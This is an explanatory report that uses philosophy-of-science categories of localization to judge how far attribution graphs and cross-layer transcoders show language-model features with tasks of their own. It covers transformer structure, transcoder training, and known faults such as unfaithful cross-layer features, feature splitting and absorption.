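# Attribution graphs and cross-layer transcoders as complex localization in language models

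## Localizing functions, and the parts of a language model

Attribution graphs are diagrams that trace how a language model arrives at a single output. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, using billions of numerical weights, which are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic began explaining outputs with attribution graphs in 2025. They first train a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for part of the model. They call its units features and usually label them in plain language. The graph then shows which features influenced which others on one prompt.

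The labelled parts and arrows in these graphs look like a division of labour, with a job for every part. To judge how far the graphs support that reading, we can separate several possibilities, as philosophers of science do. One part may perform a whole activity. Several parts may divide it, each passing its result to the next. The parts may have their own tasks and also regulate one another. Or the activity may arise from many units together, none of which has its own task. These possibilities need different evidence, and a word such as "feature" or "circuit" can suggest one of them when the evidence favours another, so each piece of the method needs its own check.

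### Decomposition and localization

The distinctions come from William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993, reissued by MIT Press in 2010), a study of how biologists and psychologists worked out mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls the book the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", a movement that centres the philosophy of science on the search for mechanisms rather than the logical analysis of theories and laws.

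A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing what its parts do and how they interact. Decomposition divides the system's overall activity into component tasks, or the system itself into component parts. Localization assigns a component task to the part that performs it. Bechtel and Richardson allow a part to be a functional unit whose pieces are scattered through the system, and they accept indirect evidence for these units, such as an experimenter's ability to selectively block one task. But they insist on realism, meaning that anyone who localizes a task is committed to the claim that something in the system actually performs it.

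Both steps are heuristics, which make a hard problem manageable by assuming something about it. Decomposition assumes that the activity consists of a few tasks, and that these interact so little that a researcher can add up their effects, at least approximately. The only way to find out whether a given system meets these assumptions is to build the explanation and check how closely it matches the system's behaviour. When heuristics fail, they fail systematically, in the systems that break their assumptions.

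Researchers look for parts in two ways. An analytic strategy starts with the physical parts. The experimenter damages or blocks one and records what the system can no longer do, or stimulates it and records what the system now does to excess. It is a mistake to infer the part's task directly from the result. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a certain resistor may make a radio hum, but that this does not make the resistor a hum-suppressor. A deficit shows that the part matters to the activity, but not what it contributes when everything works. Bechtel and Richardson think an explanation of that contribution becomes compelling only with an account of how the parts together produce the normal behaviour.

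In a synthetic strategy, researchers first conjecture a set of operations that would produce the behaviour, then look for parts that perform them. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig worked out a complete scheme of animal nutrition from little more than the chemical composition of food and waste. Food substances are more complex than waste products, so he assumed that animals only break them down. The scheme fitted his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that animals also synthesize substances they need. Any substitute that researchers train to reproduce a language model's behaviour could likewise match the model's inputs and outputs but get the steps in between wrong.

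### One part, several parts, and parts that regulate one another

Scientists often start with the simplest assumption, that a single part performs the whole activity. This is called direct or simple localization. The standard example is the work of the French surgeon Paul Broca. In 1861 he examined the brain of a patient named Leborgne, known as Tan, who had lost the power of speech, and found an egg-sized area of damage in the left frontal region. W. W. Norton's *Localization Theory Revived* recounts that Broca reserved judgment until he had more cases. These were hard to find because he needed patients with a speech deficit whose brains he could later examine, and he could not produce lesions in people as experimenters did in animals. He eventually attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex.

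Many researchers thought Broca had found the seat of language in general. In 1874, Carl Wernicke separated several language tasks and placed them in different areas. Roughly, he placed the recognition of word sounds in the temporal lobe and the control of speech movements in Broca's frontal area. On this account, Broca's area was only partly responsible for language. This is complex localization, in which several parts each perform a different task within an activity.

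The word "complex" is slightly misleading, since complex localization needs only two parts, and their arrangement can be very simple. For attribution graphs, the important feature is the direction of influence. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, says that complex localization assumes linear feedforward processing, in which each part passes its output forward and gets nothing back from the parts it feeds. "Linear" here means one step after another. In mathematics, it means that an output is a weighted sum of inputs, so a chain of steps can be linear in the first sense even if every step is nonlinear in the second. Both senses appear in the literature on attribution graphs.

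Explanations of fermentation, the conversion of sugar into alcohol by yeast, began with direct localization, moved to complex localization, and then went beyond both. Bechtel and Richardson give the subject a chapter, whose section headings, as listed by the bookseller AbeBooks, run from "zymase" through "a complex linear model" to "an integrated system". In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast still fermented sugar although it contained no living cells. He attributed this one activity to one part, a dissolved substance that he called "undoubtedly a protein" and named zymase. He left open whether zymase should be classed with the known enzymes, because they only split compounds with the help of water and fermentation seemed to be a different sort of process.

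Zymase turned out to be a set of enzymes. In the early twentieth century, biochemists such as Carl Neuberg described metabolism as a sequence of reactions, in which each enzyme acts on the product of the previous reaction. This is a textbook example of complex localization because chemists can name the reaction each enzyme catalyzes.

The discovery of coenzymes, small molecules that several of the reactions share, undermined the picture of fermentation as a linear chain. Yeast uses twelve enzymes to turn glucose into alcohol, and two shared molecules link the early steps to the late ones. Early steps use ATP, a carrier of chemical energy, and later steps make it again. A middle step consumes NAD⁺, which picks up hydrogen, and the last step restores it. If the last step is blocked, the middle one soon runs out of NAD⁺ and stops too, although it comes earlier in the route. Each enzyme still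 catalyses its own reaction, but how fast it does so depends on the state of the rest of the system. For this reason, Bechtel and Richardson call linear models of metabolism "oversimplified in the extreme". They call the alternative an integrated system, in which the parts have their own tasks and regulate one another through feedback.

Some advocates of dynamical systems theory, who describe cognition with equations for how a whole system changes over time, have argued roughly that we should stop dividing a system's work into separate tasks once all its parts affect one another. Timothy van Gelder's favourite example was the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the flywheel turns. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van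 Gelder held that this continuous loop has no subtasks, whereas a computer program for the same job would split the work into separate operations.

Bechtel answers that the governor plainly has parts with their own tasks. The valve controls the steam, the flywheel turns at some speed, and the arms convert that speed into an angle that the linkage can use. Explaining why the governor needs arms means describing a task they perform for the whole. But Bechtel concedes to van Gelder that these are not the tasks a programmer would list, since no part subtracts the actual speed from the desired one. This matters for labelled diagrams because an analysis drawn up in advance, from a description of the overall activity, can name sensible tasks that no part of the real system performs.

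Bechtel's main example of an integrated system, the visual system of the macaque monkey, is much larger. In 1991 the neuroscientists Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen published a map of it with 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of the possible number. The great majority of these connections run in both directions, so the regions do not form a chain. Yet recordings from single cells indicate that different regions process different things, such as colour, shape or movement. The return connections also look specialized. They start and end in different layers of the cortex from the forward ones, which Bechtel takes as one reason to think that they have their own tasks and do not merely blend everything together.

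Research on language has moved in the same direction. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon drew on experiments in which electrical stimulation of the cortex interrupts speech. Stimulation close to the motor cortex disturbs the movements of speaking, and stimulation further away, in front or behind, affects grammar and meaning. Deacon proposed in 1997 that areas where stimulation has the same kind of effect form loops, which settle into a stable state and then pass their result towards the motor areas. Bechtel counts this combination of feedback within groups of areas and forward flow between groups as a mechanism with distinct parts.

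Bechtel requires the parts to have only "first-order independence", enough to say what each part does before considering how the others modulate it. Bechtel and Richardson seem less confident in their 1993 book. They write that in an integrated system the organization of the whole helps to fix what each part does, and mutual dependence "may wholly blur any distinction among them". Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, were once free-living organisms, but biologists can no longer understand how they work without the cell around them. The two positions are compatible if integration comes in degrees. The visual areas would then be mildly integrated, while some more integrated systems have parts so entangled that assigning tasks to them becomes guesswork.

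### Mechanisms whose units have no task of their own

Chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity* turns to systems that, unlike those discussed so far, don't have parts with their own functions. The headings that AbeBooks lists include "Dispensing with Modules" and a section on parallel distributed processing, and the chapter concludes with "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization". Parallel distributed processing, or connectionism, models cognition with networks of simple units that send signals to one another over weighted connections and learn by changing the weights. Today's language models descend from these networks.

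A connectionist network is a mechanism in the ordinary sense, since it has parts whose interactions produce its behaviour. But it may have no intermediate level at which anyone could identify a part and say what it contributes to that behaviour.

A small memory network shows how that can happen. Suppose the network has to answer each of several input patterns with a particular output pattern, where a pattern is just a list of numbers. Write xₚ for the p-th input pattern and yₚ for the output that belongs to it. Now set the weight from input unit j to output unit i by the rule

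wᵢⱼ = Σₚ yₚᵢ xₚⱼ

that is, multiply the i-th number of each output pattern by the j-th number of its input pattern, and add up the products over all pairs. If the input patterns all have length one and are at right angles to each other, the network recalls every pair perfectly: with x₃ as input, the terms from all the other pairs cancel, and y₃ comes out. But which weight stores the third pair? None of them does, or all of them do. Each weight is a sum with a term from every pair in it. Delete one weight, and many memories get slightly worse while no single memory disappears. There is a complete mathematical explanation of how the network recalls the third pair, and it assigns that job to no part.

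The small network's processing is distributed because its weights have no separate tasks, and for the same reason it is not a complex localization. It is not an integrated system either, because signals run only from input to output, with no feedback. Feedback among parts that have tasks makes a system integrated, while processing is distributed whenever the units have no separate tasks, with or without feedback. People confuse the two because both make a system hard to explain one step at a time, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

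The word "distributed" also has a weaker sense, in which a part is distributed if its pieces are scattered across the system. Such a part can still have one well-defined task. Only the stronger claim, that there is no such task, rules out localization. *Emergence in the brain, Part II*, on The Brains Blog, describes what the stronger claim would mean for the brain. No region would carry out a well-defined function individually, and a basic function would exist only in two or more regions working together.

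Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, count the distributed case as mechanistic explanation. They use "mechanism" broadly and note that regular networks of simple nodes may have no modular structure between the single node and the whole. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, define mechanistic explanation by the two heuristics, so they regard explanations that violate both as a challenge to the whole approach. Both sides recognize the distributed case as a separate one, which is enough for sorting attribution graphs.

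The fact that something is a neural network doesn't settle where it belongs either. Bechtel describes an experiment that Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto published in 1991. They built a system of three separate networks, plus a gating network that determined which of the three responded to a given input, and trained it to report either what a letter was or where it was. In a simple version of the task, a network with no intermediate units learned to handle the "where" problem, and one with intermediate units learned to handle the "what" problem. The experimenters hadn't assigned the tasks beforehand, but they had supplied the separate networks. The result therefore shows that learning can produce a division of labour, but not how often it does so when the designers don't build in separate parts.

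The connectionist work also weakened double dissociation as evidence for separate parts. In a double dissociation, one patient loses ability A and keeps B, while another loses B and keeps A. Neuropsychologists have often inferred two separate pathways from this pattern, but David Plaut and colleagues showed in 1996 that damage to a single network can also produce it. Bechtel therefore accepts that double dissociation alone does not prove fully separate pathways. He adds that the network shows the pattern because different regions of it do different work, which is a weaker form of specialization than separate pathways.

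### Near-decomposability

Localization would almost never succeed if it required parts that do not interact at all, because few real systems have such parts. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), the social scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described a weaker condition that is usually enough. A system is nearly decomposable if each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

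Simon's illustration was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions inside them. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. An engineer can work out the temperatures in one room over the next few minutes while ignoring the neighbouring rooms. Over a day the neighbouring rooms matter, but the engineer needs only each one's average temperature.

Physics offers many such gradations. The forces that hold an atomic nucleus together involve energies of about 140 million electron volts, while the bonds that hold atoms together in a molecule involve about 5 electron volts, and the weaker bonds that fold a large molecule into shape involve about half an electron volt. A chemist can usually treat nuclei as fixed objects because chemical interactions are too weak to disturb them. William Wimsatt suggested measuring near-decomposability as the size of the interactions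 within subsystems relative to the interactions between them. Bechtel and Richardson point out that this number would estimate how wrong a researcher's predictions are likely to be if they study the parts one by one.

Strong interaction between parts greatly increases the information needed to explain a system, as the population geneticist Richard Lewontin worked out for his own field. Suppose a biologist wants to predict the genetic make-up of a population, and that there are n genes with a variants each. If the genes are inherited independently, the biologist needs only the frequencies of the variants, which takes n(a − 1) numbers. If they are linked, the biologist needs the frequency of every combination, which takes aⁿ − 1 numbers. With six genes of five variants each, the requirement grows from 24 numbers to 15,624. A system of strongly interacting parts can be explained in principle,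 but the explanation very soon becomes too long for anyone to write down or understand.

Simon argued that we should expect complex systems to be nearly decomposable, using a story about two watchmakers that Povich and Craver retell. Both make watches with a thousand parts. Tempus builds each watch as a single unit, which falls apart if a customer interrupts him before it is finished. Hora builds small stable assemblies and then combines them, so when he is interrupted he loses only the assembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Hora finishes a ten-part assembly without interruption with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Tempus finishes a watch with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about four in a hundred thousand. Simon concluded that complex organisms will evolve much faster if they are built from stable subsystems.

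The argument has a gap, because a system that evolves easily need not stay modular. Richard Levins and Wimsatt observed that even parts that start out independent can specialize and adapt to each other once they are together, which makes the system less decomposable. For biochemical pathways, the thesis *Decomposing complexity* defends studying parts in isolation but rejects near-decomposability as the wrong kind of modularity to look for.

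The watchmaker argument applies even less well to a language model. Training starts with all the weights in place and adjusts them together many thousands of times, rather than assembling the model from finished pieces, so every part adapts to every other from the beginning. Povich and Craver mention a different consideration, that systems with nearly independent parts withstand random damage better, and perhaps some pressure of that sort acts during training. But it would be unwise to assume that a language model is nearly decomposable because organisms or watches are, so its near-decomposability has to be measured.

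### Four tests

Bechtel and Richardson spread their conditions over several chapters, and other authors add to them. Four questions summarize most of these conditions for use on attribution graphs, though none of these authors sets them out as a list.

1. Does the part have its own task? Localization means nothing otherwise, and the distributed case fails exactly here. *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition* makes a similar demand: decomposition succeeds only where the parts differ from one another and their local relations matter.

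2. Does it keep that task across contexts? In a decomposable system each part has what Bechtel and Richardson call an intrinsic function, one that an investigator can understand in isolation. Stuart Glennan, another philosopher of mechanism, proposed in 1996 that it should in principle be possible to take a part out and study its properties in another setting. He later relaxed this, and Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* goes further and defends a form of decomposition in which a part's contribution varies with context. A part that changes its task therefore does not put an end to all localization. It does mean that a label from one context is no guide to the next until somebody has checked.

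3. Does influence run one way? If it does, complex localization remains possible. If the parts also act back on the parts that feed them, the system is integrated at best.

4. Are interactions weak enough to study the parts singly? This is Simon's condition, and it is a matter of degree. A system can pass the other three and still defeat the investigator, because the effect of each part depends on the state of a hundred others.

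The categories differ in the answers they require.

| | Own task | Same task across contexts | One-way influence | Weak interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct localization | Yes, the whole activity | Yes | Not at issue | Yes |
| Complex localization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or nearly |
| Integrated system | Yes | Roughly, though other parts modulate it | No | Only as a first approximation |
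| Distributed processing | No | No task to keep | Either | Usually not |

Real cases will not always fit a row. A system might have clear tasks in some places and none in others, or it might pass over a short stretch of its operation and fail over a longer one. The separate answers are then more informative than a single name for the whole system.

### What a transformer consists of

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The rest of this report refers to the transformer's basic components.

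Before a transformer processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. From then on it keeps one vector for each position in the text.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen or more in a large model. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and it is how the layers affect each other. Every later layer can use what an earlier layer added, unless a layer in between has added something that cancels it.

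In the usual design a layer has two stages. If x is the vector that arrives at a position, then

h = x + (the outputs of the attention heads)

x′ = h + MLP(h)

and x′ goes on to the next layer. (A rescaling of the numbers, called normalization, comes before each stage.)

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes positive weights over that position and all earlier ones. The weights add up to one, and together they form the head's attention pattern. The head then takes a vector from each of those positions and adds their weighted average to the residual stream. If a sentence mentions Anna and later refers to her as "she", a head might give a large weight to the position of "Anna" and so carry information about her to the position of "she". Each head uses separate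 computations to determine where information comes from and what information moves.

The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP's neurons. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers, which usually hold most of a model's weights.

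After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a single number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The standard formula for the probability of token i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising one token's logit by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies its odds by about 2.7. In practice, explaining why a model produced a certain word means explaining why that word's logit was high compared with the others.

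A program then picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A later result can affect an earlier stage only through this loop. Within one run, layers affect only later layers, and positions affect only themselves and later positions. The macaque's visual areas, by contrast, have two-way connections. For a single output, we can therefore answer the question about one-way influence from the transformer's design, without studying the particular model, but we can't answer the other three questions that way. Engineers built heads, layers and neurons as parts, but researchers have to find out whether any of them has a task of its own.

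## How a cross-layer transcoder divides a model into features

Neurons are the obvious candidates for the parts of an MLP because each is a single number that varies with the text. A researcher can collect the passages where a neuron is highest and look for what they have in common. Researchers have found neurons in vision models that appear to represent meaningful visual concepts, but many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so no single task describes them.

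*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which set out Anthropic's method, attributes this partly to superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

For example, a vector of two numbers can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−½, √3/2) for B and (−½, −√3/2) for C. A concept's strength is read by multiplying the vector by the concept's direction, number by number, and adding the products, with a negative total counted as zero. If only A is present, the vector is (1, 0), which gives 1 for A and −½, counted as zero, for B and C. If B and C are both present, the vector is (−1, 0), which gives ½ for each of them instead of 1. The three concepts can therefore share two numbers as long as they seldom occur together. Neither number represents a single concept, since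 the first changes with all three and the second goes up for B and down for C. A vector of thousands of numbers has room for many more directions than numbers, though the concepts interfere somewhat with each other's readings.

In superposition, a direction might have its own task even if no single neuron does. Researchers could therefore still localize processing that is distributed over neurons, if they can find the right directions.

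The case against neurons has weakened since 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They ranked the neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. Some earlier comparisons had instead used the MLP's outputs, which the second matrix produces by mixing the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about a hundred times larger.

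Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as those of a learned feature. Neurons mix concepts mostly when they activate more weakly. Neurons also miss very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the neuron and the learned feature that best signalled the phrase, then checked whether the phrase appeared where each was most active. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with learned features and for close to none with neurons. Neurons can therefore serve as parts in some circuits, but a list of neurons is a poor guide to everything a model represents.

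### Imitating a computation

Researchers first looked for better parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from some point in the model and rebuilds the same vector from a small number of active features:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b), x̂ = W₂f, with x̂ as close as possible to x

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output vector from its input vector, so its target is MLP(x) instead of x. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) distinguishes transcoders, which imitate the input-output behaviour of a sublayer, from autoencoders, which reconstruct activations.

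The difference matters when researchers want to connect features into a circuit. Suppose a researcher has autoencoder features on both sides of an MLP and wants to know how feature A before it affects feature B after it. The influence passes through thousands of neurons, and how much each neuron passes on depends on the rest of the input vector, so the strength of the connection from A to B changes from one input to the next. Transcoder features replace those neurons. Each feature computes a weighted sum of its input, applies one threshold, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the output. Once we know which features are active, we can compute the output using only multiplication and addition.

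Localization also needs this change from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder feature is a component of a state. As Ameisen and colleagues put it, autoencoders "decompose representations rather than computations", so a researcher might find that a vector contains "Texas" without learning which part of the model put it there or what any part does with it. A transcoder feature computes an output from an input, so it at least has the form of a part that performs a task.

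### One feature, from reading to writing

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer, so covering a whole model takes a separate one for each MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all the MLPs together. Write h(ℓ) for the vector that enters the MLP at layer ℓ, and y(ℓ) for the vector that leaves it. The CLT has a set of features at each layer, and their activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) h(ℓ))

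The matrix E(ℓ) is the encoder. Each of its rows is the direction that one feature reads. JumpReLU compares the resulting number z with a threshold θ. It returns z if z is greater than θ, and zero otherwise. The CLT then reconstructs the output of each MLP from the features at that layer and at all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The matrices D are decoders, and their columns are the vectors that features write. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open library for training these transcoders, uses the same equations with a constant added at each step.

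Ameisen and colleagues developed the method partly on an 18-layer research model. Its first layer has no MLP, so the CLT has 17 layers of features. A hypothetical feature in layer 5 responds to the word "digital" and has a threshold of 1. At every position in the prompt, the CLT takes the dot product of the feature's encoder direction and the vector there. At the position of "Digital" the result is 3.2, which exceeds the threshold, so the activation is 3.2. At another position the result is 0.6. A plain ReLU would keep this as a weak activation, but JumpReLU sets it to zero.

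The feature then adds 3.2 times its first decoder vector to the reconstruction of layer 5's output, 3.2 times its second decoder vector to that of layer 6, and so on up to layer 17. It has 13 decoder vectors in total, which can all point in different directions. These additions all happen at the position of "Digital", and only attention heads can carry their effects to other positions. If attention brings new information to this position at layer 8, other features can respond to it, but this feature doesn't read again, so its activation stays at 3.2.

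A single threshold limits what a feature can respond to. Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each of the two numbers in an addition problem, and the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two problems have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions are added in both cases. Since the first two inputs both exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must exceed it as well, so no such feature can respond to exactly the pairs that sum to 5. Ameisen and colleagues found that the CLT instead uses intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

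### Training and the replacement model

Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and thresholds to minimize the sum of two losses. The first is the squared reconstruction error, added up over layers:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

The second penalizes activity, summed over every feature i at every layer:

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated into one, and λ and c are constants chosen by the researchers. The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature adds about λ to the penalty however active it is, and the total is roughly λ times the number of active features. The penalty includes the decoder length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to compensate.

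Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its reconstruction error, normalized so that zero is perfect, was about 11.5%, and an average of 88 features were active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest CLT had 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token. In both cases, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active at a time. The two errors give only a rough comparison of how hard the models are to reconstruct, because the researchers kept the penalty coefficient λ constant across CLT sizes for the 18-layer model but raised it with size for Haiku.

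A low reconstruction error at each layer does not guarantee that the features can together replace the MLPs. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues built the replacement model, which runs the underlying model with every MLP output swapped for the CLT's reconstruction and attention computed as usual. This is a severe test because errors accumulate. The features at layer 6 read a vector that already contains errors from layer 5, whereas in training they only received vectors from the underlying model.

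With the largest CLT, the 18-layer replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the underlying model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers sampled these prompts at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, leaving out its books. They kept only cases in which the underlying model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removed easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. The sample also contains none of the underlying model's mistakes, so the test doesn't measure whether the replacement model makes the same ones. CLTs did better on this test than separate transcoders for each layer, which did better than neurons with weak activations set to zero.

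Shabalin and Piotrowski later narrowed the last of these gaps and, on one measure, reversed it. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained one linear correction to the output. The resulting model had much higher reconstruction error than one built from per-layer transcoders, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

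Other groups have since trained open CLTs. Draye and colleagues report that theirs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B account for about 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs and have a replacement score of 0.8. This score means roughly that 80% of the influence on the output runs from the input tokens through features, and the rest comes from reconstruction errors. The Llama transcoder has 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, about a million in all, and took 17 hours to train on eight GPUs. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs on open models and reproduced many of the original findings, so the method evidently doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Anthropic's models.

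None of these figures establishes that a CLT computes its outputs the way the model does. Anthropic's researchers illustrate the problem on the Transformer Circuits Thread with a network that turns each number in a vector into its absolute value. Two neurons per number do this exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder could learn the same pairs, but the researchers show that it can also match the outputs by a different mechanism. The activity penalty could lead a transcoder to such a mechanism. If a particular vector of fifty numbers recurs in the training data, a faithful copy of the network needs fifty active features to process it, while a transcoder that has a feature for recognizing the whole vector and writing out the whole answer needs only that one.

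### What a feature localizes

Unlike a neuron, which sits at one place in the model, a CLT feature reads at one layer and may write to a dozen. Its description does not specify which neurons perform the corresponding computation in the underlying model. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features contribute mainly to one layer or a few, some have strong outputs all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

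A part scattered across layers can still be localized, but only if something in the system really performs its task. If a feature reads at layer 5 and writes to layers 5 through 12, the MLPs in those layers would together have to add what the feature adds, in response to what it reads at layer 5.

A single cross-layer feature is sometimes a plausible account of what several MLPs do. In many models the vectors in the residual stream grow as they pass through the layers, so a piece of information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers keep strengthening it. If several MLPs only amplify "digital", it is reasonable to treat them as one part spread across layers. A single feature describes that part more simply than eight would, and it also shortens the paths in an attribution graph.

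In other cases, the layers perform different steps in turn. Layer 5 might work out one fact, and layer 9 might use it to work out a second. A CLT can represent this with two features, one at each layer. It can also use a single feature at layer 5 that writes both results, if the second can be predicted from what that feature reads. The penalty is lower for the single feature. Two clearly active features add about 2λ, while one adds at most λ however many layers it writes to. Even where tanh has not levelled off, the joined decoder length of a feature that writes vectors of equal length to k layers grows only with √k. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates the problem in a small network that computes a logical function by a known method. The CLT produced the right outputs, but it replaced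 a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations and assigned the second step to a part of the network that performs only the first.

When a feature writes to many layers, what it reads is better localized than what it writes. Its encoder direction detects a condition at a specific layer and position, and a researcher can check whether that condition holds in the underlying model. Its output summarizes what several MLPs contribute and doesn't show whether they act as one part or as a sequence.

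Shabalin and Piotrowski tried to match features directly to neurons in 13 open per-layer transcoders. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, the full set of features a transcoder has learned. But they are active so often that in the later layers of the Gemma 3 models they account for from 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

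The neuron features also seem to account for most of the similarity between the transcoder and the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the two respond to small changes in the input, on a scale where 1 means the responses match in direction. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, other researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the matching neuron features cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Neuron features like these are strong candidates for localization because each corresponds to a specific part of the model itself.

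Shabalin and Piotrowski also took a preliminary look at two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the model's computation. The correlation alone is not strong evidence for this, because a feature that accurately summarized the work of eight layers would also not resemble a single neuron, which belongs to only one layer.

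### Splitting and absorption

A feature counts as a part only if it has its own task, whatever its physical basis. In many cases it is doubtful that a feature does, because sparse dictionaries have two known faults.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues often label a feature by the word it promotes, as in "say 'during'". To test such labels, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features also appeared to be less general in larger CLTs.

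In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for American cities and another for New York. Both should be active on a text about New York. But if the New York feature also writes whatever the general feature would have written, the general one can stay inactive, which lowers the penalty because one fewer feature is active. The general feature then represents American cities except New York. Its label is accurate for most cities, and a researcher who looks only at examples where it is active will not see the exception.

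Splitting and absorption both complicate a claim of localization. Splitting shows that no single feature has the task "say 'during'". Each feature might still have a narrower task, such as promoting the word in accounts of historical events, in which case the label was merely too broad. It is harder to tell whether the model itself distinguishes these contexts or the transcoder has imposed the distinction. Absorption raises more doubt, because it is hard to believe that a model has a part for recognizing every American city but one. The penalty used to train the transcoder naturally produces such an exception, and the underlying model was never subject to that penalty.

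*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) offers some evidence that the distinctions come from the transcoder. Its experiments trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, on a small four-layer model. The number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, and a geometric check indicated that the larger dictionaries were splitting old features rather than capturing new ones. If the narrower tasks belonged to the model, the number of features in use should level off once the dictionary has one for each task. It did not, although 32,000 features may be too few to reach that point.

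Their own method showed no such growth. It divides the model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. At four capacities, the largest eight times the smallest, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to a strict requirement that, for any given input, removing any combination of the pieces marked as unnecessary must not change the output much. If the method split one piece into many near-copies and marked only one as necessary, the output would be far too large whenever the others stayed in. The method does not fully meet this requirement, since a search found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

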